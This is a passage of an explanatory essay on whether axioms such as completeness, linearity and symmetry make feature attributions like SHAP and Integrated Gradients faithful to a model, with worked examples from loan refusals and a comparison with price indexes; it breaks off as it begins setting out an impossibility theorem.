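# Do axioms make a feature attribution faithful to the model? Impossibility theorems and a comparison with price indexes

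## What is a feature attribution, and when is it faithful?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input contributed to the model's output in a single case. Suppose a bank's model predicts an applicant's probability of default from income, length of credit history, card utilisation (the share of available credit already drawn) and other features. The model gives one applicant a high probability, and the bank turns her down. An attribution method then assigns each feature a score for that output. It might give utilisation a large positive score, her short credit history a smaller positive one, and income a slightly negative one.

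The method starts from a model, an input and a baseline. The model is a function f that takes several features and returns a number. The input x = (x₁, x₂, …) is the case at hand. The baseline x′ is a reference input, or a distribution of them, that the method compares x with. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the population average or a draw from the training data. The attribution is a vector of scores φ = (φ₁, φ₂, …). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that most methods of this kind aim to divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′). For the loan, a sensible baseline is an applicant the bank approved, and the scores then explain why this person did worse than that one. Changing the baseline changes the comparison and therefore the scores. For an X-ray, the features are pixels and the baseline is often an all-black image.

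The simplest of the methods that need no baseline is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature moves slightly from its current value. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two methods at the centre of the dispute over axioms, both need a baseline. SHAP averages the change a feature makes over all the orders in which the features could be added, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

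These scores are widely used. In a survey of 118 British financial firms, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method. The two most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of features (72%), and Shapley-based scores such as SHAP (64%). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in clinical trials, intensive care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemical binding. In one case, a team used Shapley values to decide which eligibility rules for a clinical trial mattered. The team took values near zero to mean that a rule "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patient survival.

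People want the scores for several purposes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, group these under checking models and their data, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change to get a different result. The law adds another purpose. An American lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed generating these notices from Shapley values, and the bank has filed for a patent on the procedure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use this as their test case. An applicant could one day be given the highest-scoring features as the reasons for her refusal, so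 it matters whether the attribution is accurate.

### Three things "faithful" can mean

The usual word for true, here, is faithful. It covers at least three different relations between the scores and the model.

The least demanding requirement is that the scores add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its output for the baseline. If that difference is 9.5 points, the scores must total 9.5. This rules out some lists of scores, but it is only one equation, however many features there are, and a list that puts all 9.5 points on the applicant's postcode also satisfies it.

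In a more useful sense, an attribution is faithful if its scores let somebody predict what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues use the term "counterfactual model behaviour" for the outputs of f as one feature moves within some chosen distance of its actual value. For example, somebody might want to know whether a higher credit score would lower the predicted risk of default, or whether the predicted disease depends on the watermark in the corner of the X-ray. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same idea to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. An observer tries to predict the model's output on a slightly altered question, once with the explanation and once without. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions.

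The first two senses can come apart in an ordinary loan decision. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four black marks. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default (the probability on a stretched scale) by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect evenly:

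| Factor | Shapley score | Fall in log-odds if the applicant fixes this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The Shapley scores add up to the 9.5 points that need explaining. A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But the applicant would gain most by fixing one of the two factors the notice leaves out. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

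The right-hand column shows the effect of changing one feature at a time. That is only one of the things we might want to know about the model, so the column isn't necessarily the correct one. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so both one-at-a-time effects are zero, and a notice based on them would leave out the reason the applicant lost points.

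In the most demanding sense, an explanation is faithful if its steps match the steps of the model's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate values implied by the explanation to be close to the actual ones at each layer of the network. A list of scores has no steps, so it could at best summarise an explanation of that kind. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction and classifies methods that explain a finished model from outside as behavioural.

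How far the second and third senses differ depends on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much of the literature tacitly assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, a complete account of a model's behaviour also settles how it reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the assumption, because they don't count two models as reasoning in the same way if their algorithms differ, even when their outputs agree. They seem to be right, since there is usually more than one way to compute a function. But most of the uses above do not depend on the assumption, since the rejected applicant and the doctor worried about a watermark need the second sense.

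None of the three is about the world outside the model. Suppose a disease is linked to high blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. Haufe and colleagues use this example to show that a score for age can be true of the model and still mislead a doctor who takes it as evidence that age and the disease are linked. They conclude that faithfulness to the model is insufficient for most of what people want from attributions. That may well be so, but whether the scores are true of the model is a separate question that should be answered first.

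### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be convincing, which is different from being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose statement of this distinction is standard in the field, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and wrongly believes that she knows what the prediction is based on. They complain that many authors conflate the two properties, and one of their examples is the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP.

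Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that nobody can test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation than without it is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

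The same problem arises when people use attributions to decide whether to trust a model's prediction. Haufe and colleagues observe that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if she learned that the model based it on the patch of tissue she had picked out herself. But a method that always highlighted suspicious-looking tissue would pass that check every time, whatever the model was doing.

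### Sharper definitions

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that researchers treated faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so determined critics can always find an input on which it is wrong, and they kept doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a graded notion instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) provides one with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have covered the altered inputs that those interventions create. For example, if a tester blanks out half of an X-ray, the result is unlike any image in the training set, and the model's output on it may reveal little about how the model handles real X-rays.

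Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified relation". Completing it requires specifying what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine their results into a verdict. They show that three popular measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity checks whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input is perturbed. Sufficiency checks whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the output, and comprehensiveness checks whether deleting those features lowers it. They attribute the disagreement to the measures testing different claims, not to faults in the measures. A list of scores alone does not determine which claim someone is making with it.

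How an attribution will be used can settle part of the question. A refusal notice explains why the bank refused an applicant rather than approved her, so Shanklin and colleagues think the baseline should be somebody close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, although its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat joint effects, like the 4 points in the table.

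### The argument from axioms to trust

Human judgement is a poor guide to faithfulness, so a proof is appealing. In this field, an axiom is a property that a method must have for all models and all inputs. One axiom is that a feature the model never uses gets a score of zero. Another, called completeness, is that the scores add up. Sarpong and Commey list as an advantage of axioms that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method and holds on every benchmark. Nobody has to check it again for a new model.

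To get from there to trust, the argument would have to run like this:

1. The method satisfies axiom A.
2. A is desirable: an attribution method ought to have this property.
3. So the scores that the method produces can be believed.

The first line is a mathematical claim, and proofs of it exist for the well-known methods. The second is a judgement, but often one that is hard to dispute. **The step from the second line to the third is in question.** People do take this step, or one like it. Bilodeau and colleagues report that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are often motivated by properties such as completeness, and that these methods are "commonly considered more reliable" than simpler ones.

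Whether the step is valid depends on what "believed" means. If it means only that the scores add up, and A is completeness, then the third line follows because it repeats the first. If it means that the scores predict counterfactual model behaviour, the argument also needs the premise that, for models like this one, a method with property A gives scores that predict correctly. Calling A "desirable" does not establish that premise. A property may be desirable merely because lacking it would be a defect, in which case a method that has it avoids only that defect. This is roughly why Haufe and colleagues call axioms "meaningful sanity checks". One popular axiom requires identical scores for any two models that compute the same function, so a method that satisfies it cannot be used to distinguish their internal steps.

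Defenders can strengthen the argument by adding axioms until only one method satisfies them all. For those who accept the axioms, the choice of method is then no longer arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the method is faithful, because there may be no faithful method among the candidates.

Economists have argued for about a century over a similar problem with price indexes, which combine the changes in many prices into one number. They too list desirable properties, have proved that no formula has them all, and disagree about which to give up. The comparison is useful because parts of the mathematics carry over, and because anyone can run the rival formulas on the same prices and measure how much the choice of formula changes the result.

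### A function small enough to check by hand

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1 if the attribution is complete. The derivatives are x₂² with respect to x₁ and 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₂, so the gradient at the input is (1, 2). The gradient approximates the effect of small changes well. Raising x₁ to 1.1 raises the output to 1.1, and raising x₂ to 1.1 instead raises it to 1.21.

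The gradient poorly predicts the effect of large changes. Setting either feature back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts a fall of 1 for one feature and 2 for the other.

Under the infidelity measure, the best scores depend on which perturbations the tester chooses. For a perturbation I, which moves the input from x to x − I, the measure takes the squared gap between the predicted change φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ and the actual change f(x) − f(x − I), then averages it over the chosen perturbations. With tiny perturbations in all directions, the best list of scores is very nearly the gradient, (1, 2). If the tester removes one feature at a time, the best list is (1, 1). If the tester only removes both together, every list that sums to 1 has zero infidelity, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the measure only requires the scores to add up to the total change. If all three removals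 are equally likely, the best list is (2/3, 2/3), which predicts none of the three changes exactly.

All these figures depend on f alone. One network might square x₂ and then multiply by x₁, and another might multiply x₁ by x₂ twice, but the figures would be the same for both.

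## Which axioms define the main methods, and why do methods that satisfy them disagree?

Two papers from 2017 made axioms the standard defence of feature attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Each paper listed properties that an attribution method should have and claimed that only one method in a certain class has them all. Yet the two methods give different scores even for x₁ × x₂², the function from the previous section.

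### Why experiments were not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separates good attributions from bad ones. A common test for image models alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. A large fall may mean that the method picked the right pixels, or only that the altered picture is unlike the training images, as with the half-blanked X-ray.

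Another test measures how much of the total score lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. This penalises a method for correctly reporting that the model relies on the background. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, IG gave high scores to the leaf as well as the insect, and the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

When an explanation looks wrong, the cause could be the altered data, the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experiment they could think of distinguished these causes. They conclude that axioms rule out faults in the method, but proving that a method satisfies the axioms rules out only faults that would violate one of them.

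### The axioms

Fix the input x and the baseline x′, and write φᵢ(f) for the score that a method gives feature i of the model f.

| Axiom | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (efficiency, local accuracy) | φ₁(f) + φ₂(f) + … = f(x) − f(x′) | The scores add up to the difference in output |
| Dummy (null player) | If f never varies with feature i, then φᵢ(f) = 0 | An unused feature scores zero |
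| Linearity | φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g) | A weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of scores |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ(f) = φⱼ(f) | Interchangeable features with equal values score the same |
| Implementation invariance | If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then φ(f) = φ(g) | Only the function matters, not the network that computes it |

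Linearity requires, for example, that if a bank averages the outputs of two risk models, each feature's attribution for the averaged model is the average of its attributions for the two models. Symmetry applies to x₁ + x₂ when both features go from 0 to 1, but not when one goes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. It never applies directly to x₁ × x₂², because swapping the features changes the function.

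DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. Both pass scores backwards through a network one layer at a time, and Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function, yet each method scores them differently. SHAP and IG satisfy the axiom because they use only the function's outputs or its gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues also used a weaker axiom than completeness, called sensitivity. It requires that if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement. For example, if a function of one feature rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, although the output has risen by 1 from the baseline at x = 0.

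Completeness, dummy and linearity together determine the scores for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions. If a model depends on feature j alone, dummy requires every other feature to score zero, so completeness requires feature j to get the whole difference in output. Linearity extends this to sums. For example, every method that satisfies the three axioms gives 3x₁ + x₂² the scores (3, 1) when the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). **Any disagreement between such methods must therefore come from interactions**, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

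Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that for smooth models, any method with these three properties gives each feature its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that comes from the model's curvature. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, because every method that satisfies them resembles gradient times distance, which is crude. This criticism is fair when the model is nearly linear. For x₁ × x₂², however, gradient times distance gives (1, 2), which exceeds the required total by 2. The remainders must therefore sum to −2, and the three axioms don't determine how to divide that between the features.

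### Shapley's formula

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem concerns games in which players cooperate and must then divide what they have earned. For attribution, the players are the d features. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every set S of features, meant to be the model's output when only the features in S are known. By convention v is shifted so that knowing nothing is worth zero. The Shapley value of feature i is

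φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first bracket is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. So the formula gives the average change that a feature makes on arrival.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity for every value function. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. If a value function equals 1 when all the members of some group T are present and 0 otherwise, players outside T make no difference, so by dummy they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness they get equal shares of the 1. Every value function is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity determines the shares for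 every value function.

The function x₁ × x₂² is one of these games. If an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0, the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley scores are (1/2, 1/2). The exponent doesn't affect the scores, which would be the same for x₁ × x₂¹⁰⁰. The same rule split the loan applicant's 4 points evenly between credit history and utilisation.

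The proof is short because the axioms are strong. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) note in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* that some game theorists called some of these axioms "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

### From Shapley to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee began with a class of explanations. An additive explanation approximates the model near one input by

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …,

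where each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They showed that six existing methods have this form, including DeepLIFT and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input. They then required three properties. Local accuracy is completeness under another name. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to score zero. Consistency compares two models: if feature i adds at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

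Their Theorem 1 states that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. It relies on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry. Lundberg and Lee argued that symmetry is redundant here, but it isn't redundant for the properties as they state them. Suppose a rule always adds the features in the same order and credits each with the change it makes. The scores add up, absent features get zero, and a feature that adds more in every situation also adds more in this one. The rule therefore has all three properties, but it doesn't give the Shapley values. For x₁ × x₂², it gives (0, 1) when x₁ goes first. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a later proof whose conditions include a restricted form of symmetry.

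That gap is easy to close. The more serious limitation, which Lundberg and Lee state themselves, is that the result holds "for a given simplified input mapping". This mapping determines what the model receives when a feature is absent, and so fixes the value function. A model that takes ten inputs normally has no output when given only seven, so someone has to define one before the theorem applies.

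### Integrated Gradients

IG comes from a different branch of the same literature. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended Shapley's idea to continuous quantities, and economists used the extension to share the cost of a joint project among people who demand different amounts of it. The project's cost corresponds to the model's output, each person's demand to a feature's value, and each person's bill to a score. The formula is

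IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the average of the model's gradient with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes between them. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

For x₁ × x₂² the line runs through the points (t, t). The gradient there is t² for x₁ and 2t² for x₂, and these integrate to 1/3 and 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the general rule that IG divides the output of a product of powers in proportion to the exponents when the baseline is zero. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, IG attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, while the Shapley method splits the output evenly, which they consider naive for such a function.

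A path method adds up the gradient along a chosen path from baseline to input, such as a straight line, and different paths can give different scores. Baseline Shapley, which sets absent features to their values in a single baseline, can also be described this way. Each order of adding the features corresponds to a path along the edges of a box, and the Shapley value averages the scores from all these paths.

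| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of those two (baseline Shapley) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight line (IG) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Once anticlockwise round the unit square, then x₁ first | −1 | 2 |

All five rows add up to 1. All five rules also satisfy dummy, linearity and implementation invariance.

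### The uniqueness claim for IG, and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG in two steps, both of which had gaps. First, they claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. For this they cited a theorem that Eric Friedman had proved for cost sharing in 2004. Second, they claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

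Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the gap in the first step. Friedman's theorem is about cost sharing, and it assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody gets a negative bill. A machine-learning model's output can fall when a feature increases, so its attributions must sometimes be negative, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem covers only routes on which no feature reverses direction. Without its assumptions, routes like the one in the table's last row are also allowed. That route gives x₁ a score of −1, although raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the square. Each extra lap would lower x₁'s score by another 1 and raise x₂'s by 1.

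Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, this axiom implies that the method is a path method without backtracking, or an average of several. The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part.

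Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, examined the second step. Symmetry restricts the route only when two features share both a baseline value and an input value, so it doesn't require a straight line for an applicant whose age and income differ. Lerma and Lucas gave a formula for a route that is straight when the two features match and bends otherwise, which satisfies the axiom as stated. They call this example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. But researchers use other routes for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the route to the model to reduce noise, and the paper includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

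Lerma and Lucas also found a problem with completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. The Cantor staircase meets this condition and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would give its only feature a score of 0, where completeness requires 1. Completeness does hold if the model's steepness has an upper limit and the gradient exists at almost every point of the route. Ordinary networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, a network that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ has no gradient where they are equal, so the condition fails if the route runs along that line.

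### How much freedom remains

Even the repaired result does not single out IG, because averaging attributions over several paths from the baseline to the input also satisfies its axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, using the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3). IG gives scores of (1, 0), with all the credit going to x₁ because it is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2). They wrote that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective", but also objected that Shapley's method is slow and feeds the model odd mixtures of input and baseline.

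For x₁ × x₂², the axioms restrict the score of x₁ to between 1/3 and 1/2. The repaired theorem shows that any method satisfying completeness, dummy, linearity and non-decreasing positivity averages over routes that only go up or to the right. On each route, the score of x₁ is the integral of x₂² with respect to x₁. Symmetry requires the average score to stay the same if we reflect every route in the diagonal, so we can average each route's score with that of its mirror image. By Green's theorem, the result is 1/3 plus the integral of |x₁ − x₂| over the area between the route and the diagonal. This integral is 0 for the straight line, which is the diagonal itself, and reaches its maximum of 1/6 for a route along the edges, where the area is a whole triangle.

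So the axioms allow x₁ any score from 1/3 to 1/2. IG gives it 1/3, baseline Shapley gives it 1/2, and weighted averages of the two methods give every score in between. IG's scores are in the same ratio as the gradient, 1 to 2, and Shapley's are in the same ratio as the effects of removing one feature at a time, 1 to 1. But neither method's scores match the size of either kind of change. For example, removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, not by 1/3 or 1/2.

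Further axioms can single out one method, but which method depends on the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several uniqueness results for IG, each with its own additional requirements. One requirement is affine scale invariance, under which switching a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its score. IG is the only method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry among methods that follow a single route without backtracking. Baseline Shapley also satisfies affine scale invariance, but it is outside this class because it averages over many routes.

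Another of their results uses proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), the total is 64. IG gives (16, 48), which is in the required ratio, while baseline Shapley gives (19, 45). Proportionality makes sense for investors whose joint return depends on the total they invest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural in machine learning, where the features may be an age and an income.

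Another axiom, demand monotonicity, favours Shapley. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists this requirement, which says that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its score. In the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂), raising x₁ from 1 to 4 while x₂ stays at 3 raises the output from 1 to 3. But x₂ is now the smaller feature, so IG's score for x₁ falls from 1 to 0. An analyst tracking that score would conclude that x₁ had stopped mattering, even though raising it tripled the output. Baseline Shapley's score for x₁ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

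Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest choosing among the less common axioms according to context. This seems the right way to read the uniqueness theorems, because each one identifies the method that follows from a set of axioms, and somebody still has to justify those axioms for each use.

### Compared with what?

The scores also depend on the baseline, which the axioms do not specify. For x₁ × x₂² and the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores to (0, 1) under both methods. The total is still 1, but x₂ gets all of it because only x₂ now differs from the baseline.

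With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel in a photograph a score of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the photograph shows a blackbird. Some users average scores from a black and a white baseline, and others average over baselines drawn from the training images.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They admit that random noise would meet these conditions as well as a black image does, but mention as one advantage of black that it may produce cleaner pictures of edges. Their axioms were meant to replace judgements about whether an explanation looks right, yet choosing a baseline for its cleaner pictures relies on such a judgement.

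### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

For Shapley values the choice is wider, because the value function must give the model's output for every possible set of known features. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several ways of doing this:

- A baseline value function sets the unknown features to their values in one reference input.
- A marginal value function does the same for many reference inputs drawn from the data, and averages the outputs.
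- A conditional value function averages the output over only those cases in the data that match the input on the known features.

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are statistically independent, but features in real data rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the marginal version.

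*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which doesn't use x₂. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to explain.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
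| Value with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Value with only x₂ known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| **Score of x₂** | **1/4** | **0** |

The columns differ in one place. Somebody who learns that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1 and so that the output is 1. The conditional version counts this inference as a contribution from x₂. If x₂ arrives first it adds 1/2, if it arrives second it adds nothing, and the average is 1/4. **Conditional SHAP therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.**

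Sundararajan and Najmi explain that this doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because Shapley's axioms apply to the value function v, and under the conditional definition v changes when x₂ becomes known. The axiom holds for v but not for the model f, which is what the user wanted to understand.

They found the same thing on real data when they trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional Shapley values gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Scores like these could badly mislead an auditor checking that a lender's model ignores an applicant's sex.

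The conditional version also breaks down when the data are sparse. Suppose a patient's value on every feature is unique in the data, as is common with precise measurements. Learning any single feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference in output and the rest get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made the scores equal, even for sex and body mass index. Treating nearby patients as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on what counts as nearby. Because the different versions give such different results, Sundararajan and Najmi call SHAP's uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason for choosing one.

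Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of x₁ on the output, one should set x₁ by hand and leave the other inputs distributed as usual. This gives the marginal value function. Observing x₁ instead would also give information about the other inputs. The argument needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world, such as whether income affects credit history. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than the definition it approximated, and attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately were a mistake.

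The marginal version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ agree on every real case. For the input (1, 1), however, the marginal scores are (1/2, 0) for the first model and (5.5, −5) for the second. The difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). The conditional scores are (1/4, 1/4) for both models, and would be the same for the model x₂, so they don't show which of two perfectly correlated features a model uses. The marginal scores do show this, but only by relying on outputs that nobody had reason to check during training.

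The two sides also disagree about symmetry. Take the model x₁ + x₂ with the input (2, 2), where x₁ averages 1.9 in the data and x₂ averages 1.5. Both versions give scores of 0.1 and 0.5 if the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that x₂ is further from its average and so contributes more to the unusual output. Lundstrom and colleagues' version of the axiom for distributions of baselines requires equal scores only if the features' baseline values are statistically interchangeable. The example doesn't violate that version, because the two averages differ.

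Kumar and colleagues generalized from such difficulties in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), arguing that Shapley values have mathematical problems as measures of importance and that the remedies add complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen and colleagues, who included both inventors of SHAP, replied that neither value function is right in general. A lender explaining a decision should be true to the model and use the marginal version. A biologist looking for genes that carry information about a disease should be true to the data and may prefer the conditional version.

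This is a sensible answer, and for the question of faithfulness it favours the marginal version or a single baseline. The refused applicant wants to know how the bank's model responds to her record, so a score for a feature the model ignores would mislead her. The reason for this choice comes from her question rather than from Shapley's axioms, because each value function yields scores that satisfy all of the axioms.

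## What does the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods prove?

The axioms leave the choice of method, baseline and value function open. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that two of the most popular axioms, completeness and linearity, also don't guarantee that the resulting scores reveal anything about the model. They posted their theorem in December 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It shows that somebody who sees only the scores of a complete and linear method, and knows little else about the model, can't count on doing better than a coin toss when predicting how the model behaves near the input. The result covers IG, baseline Shapley values and the marginal version of SHAP.

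### A user with nothing but the scores

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that "understanding a model" is well defined only for a specific task, and they consider two. In the recourse task, a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, such as whether a higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk. In the spurious-features task, they want to know whether the output depends at all on a feature near a given input, such as the watermark on the X-ray.

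Both tasks require choosing between two hypotheses about the model's output when feature j varies within a distance δ of its value xⱼ and the other features stay fixed. In the spurious-features task, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over that range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly.

The user gets the list of scores φ(f) and applies a rule h, which turns the list into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. "Reject if the watermark's score is above 0.1" is a simple rule of this kind. A rule can also be very complicated and use every score on the list. Two numbers measure its performance:

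- **Specificity** is the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) among models for which the null hypothesis is true.
- **Sensitivity** is the lowest value of h(φ(f)) among models for which the alternative is true.

Specificity is therefore the guaranteed chance of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting a false one. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. A user who ignores the attribution scores and rejects at random with probability q has sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, which always sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

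### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem requires completeness, but it requires linearity only for models of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each feature must get the score its own function would get as a one-feature model. Feature j therefore gets fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

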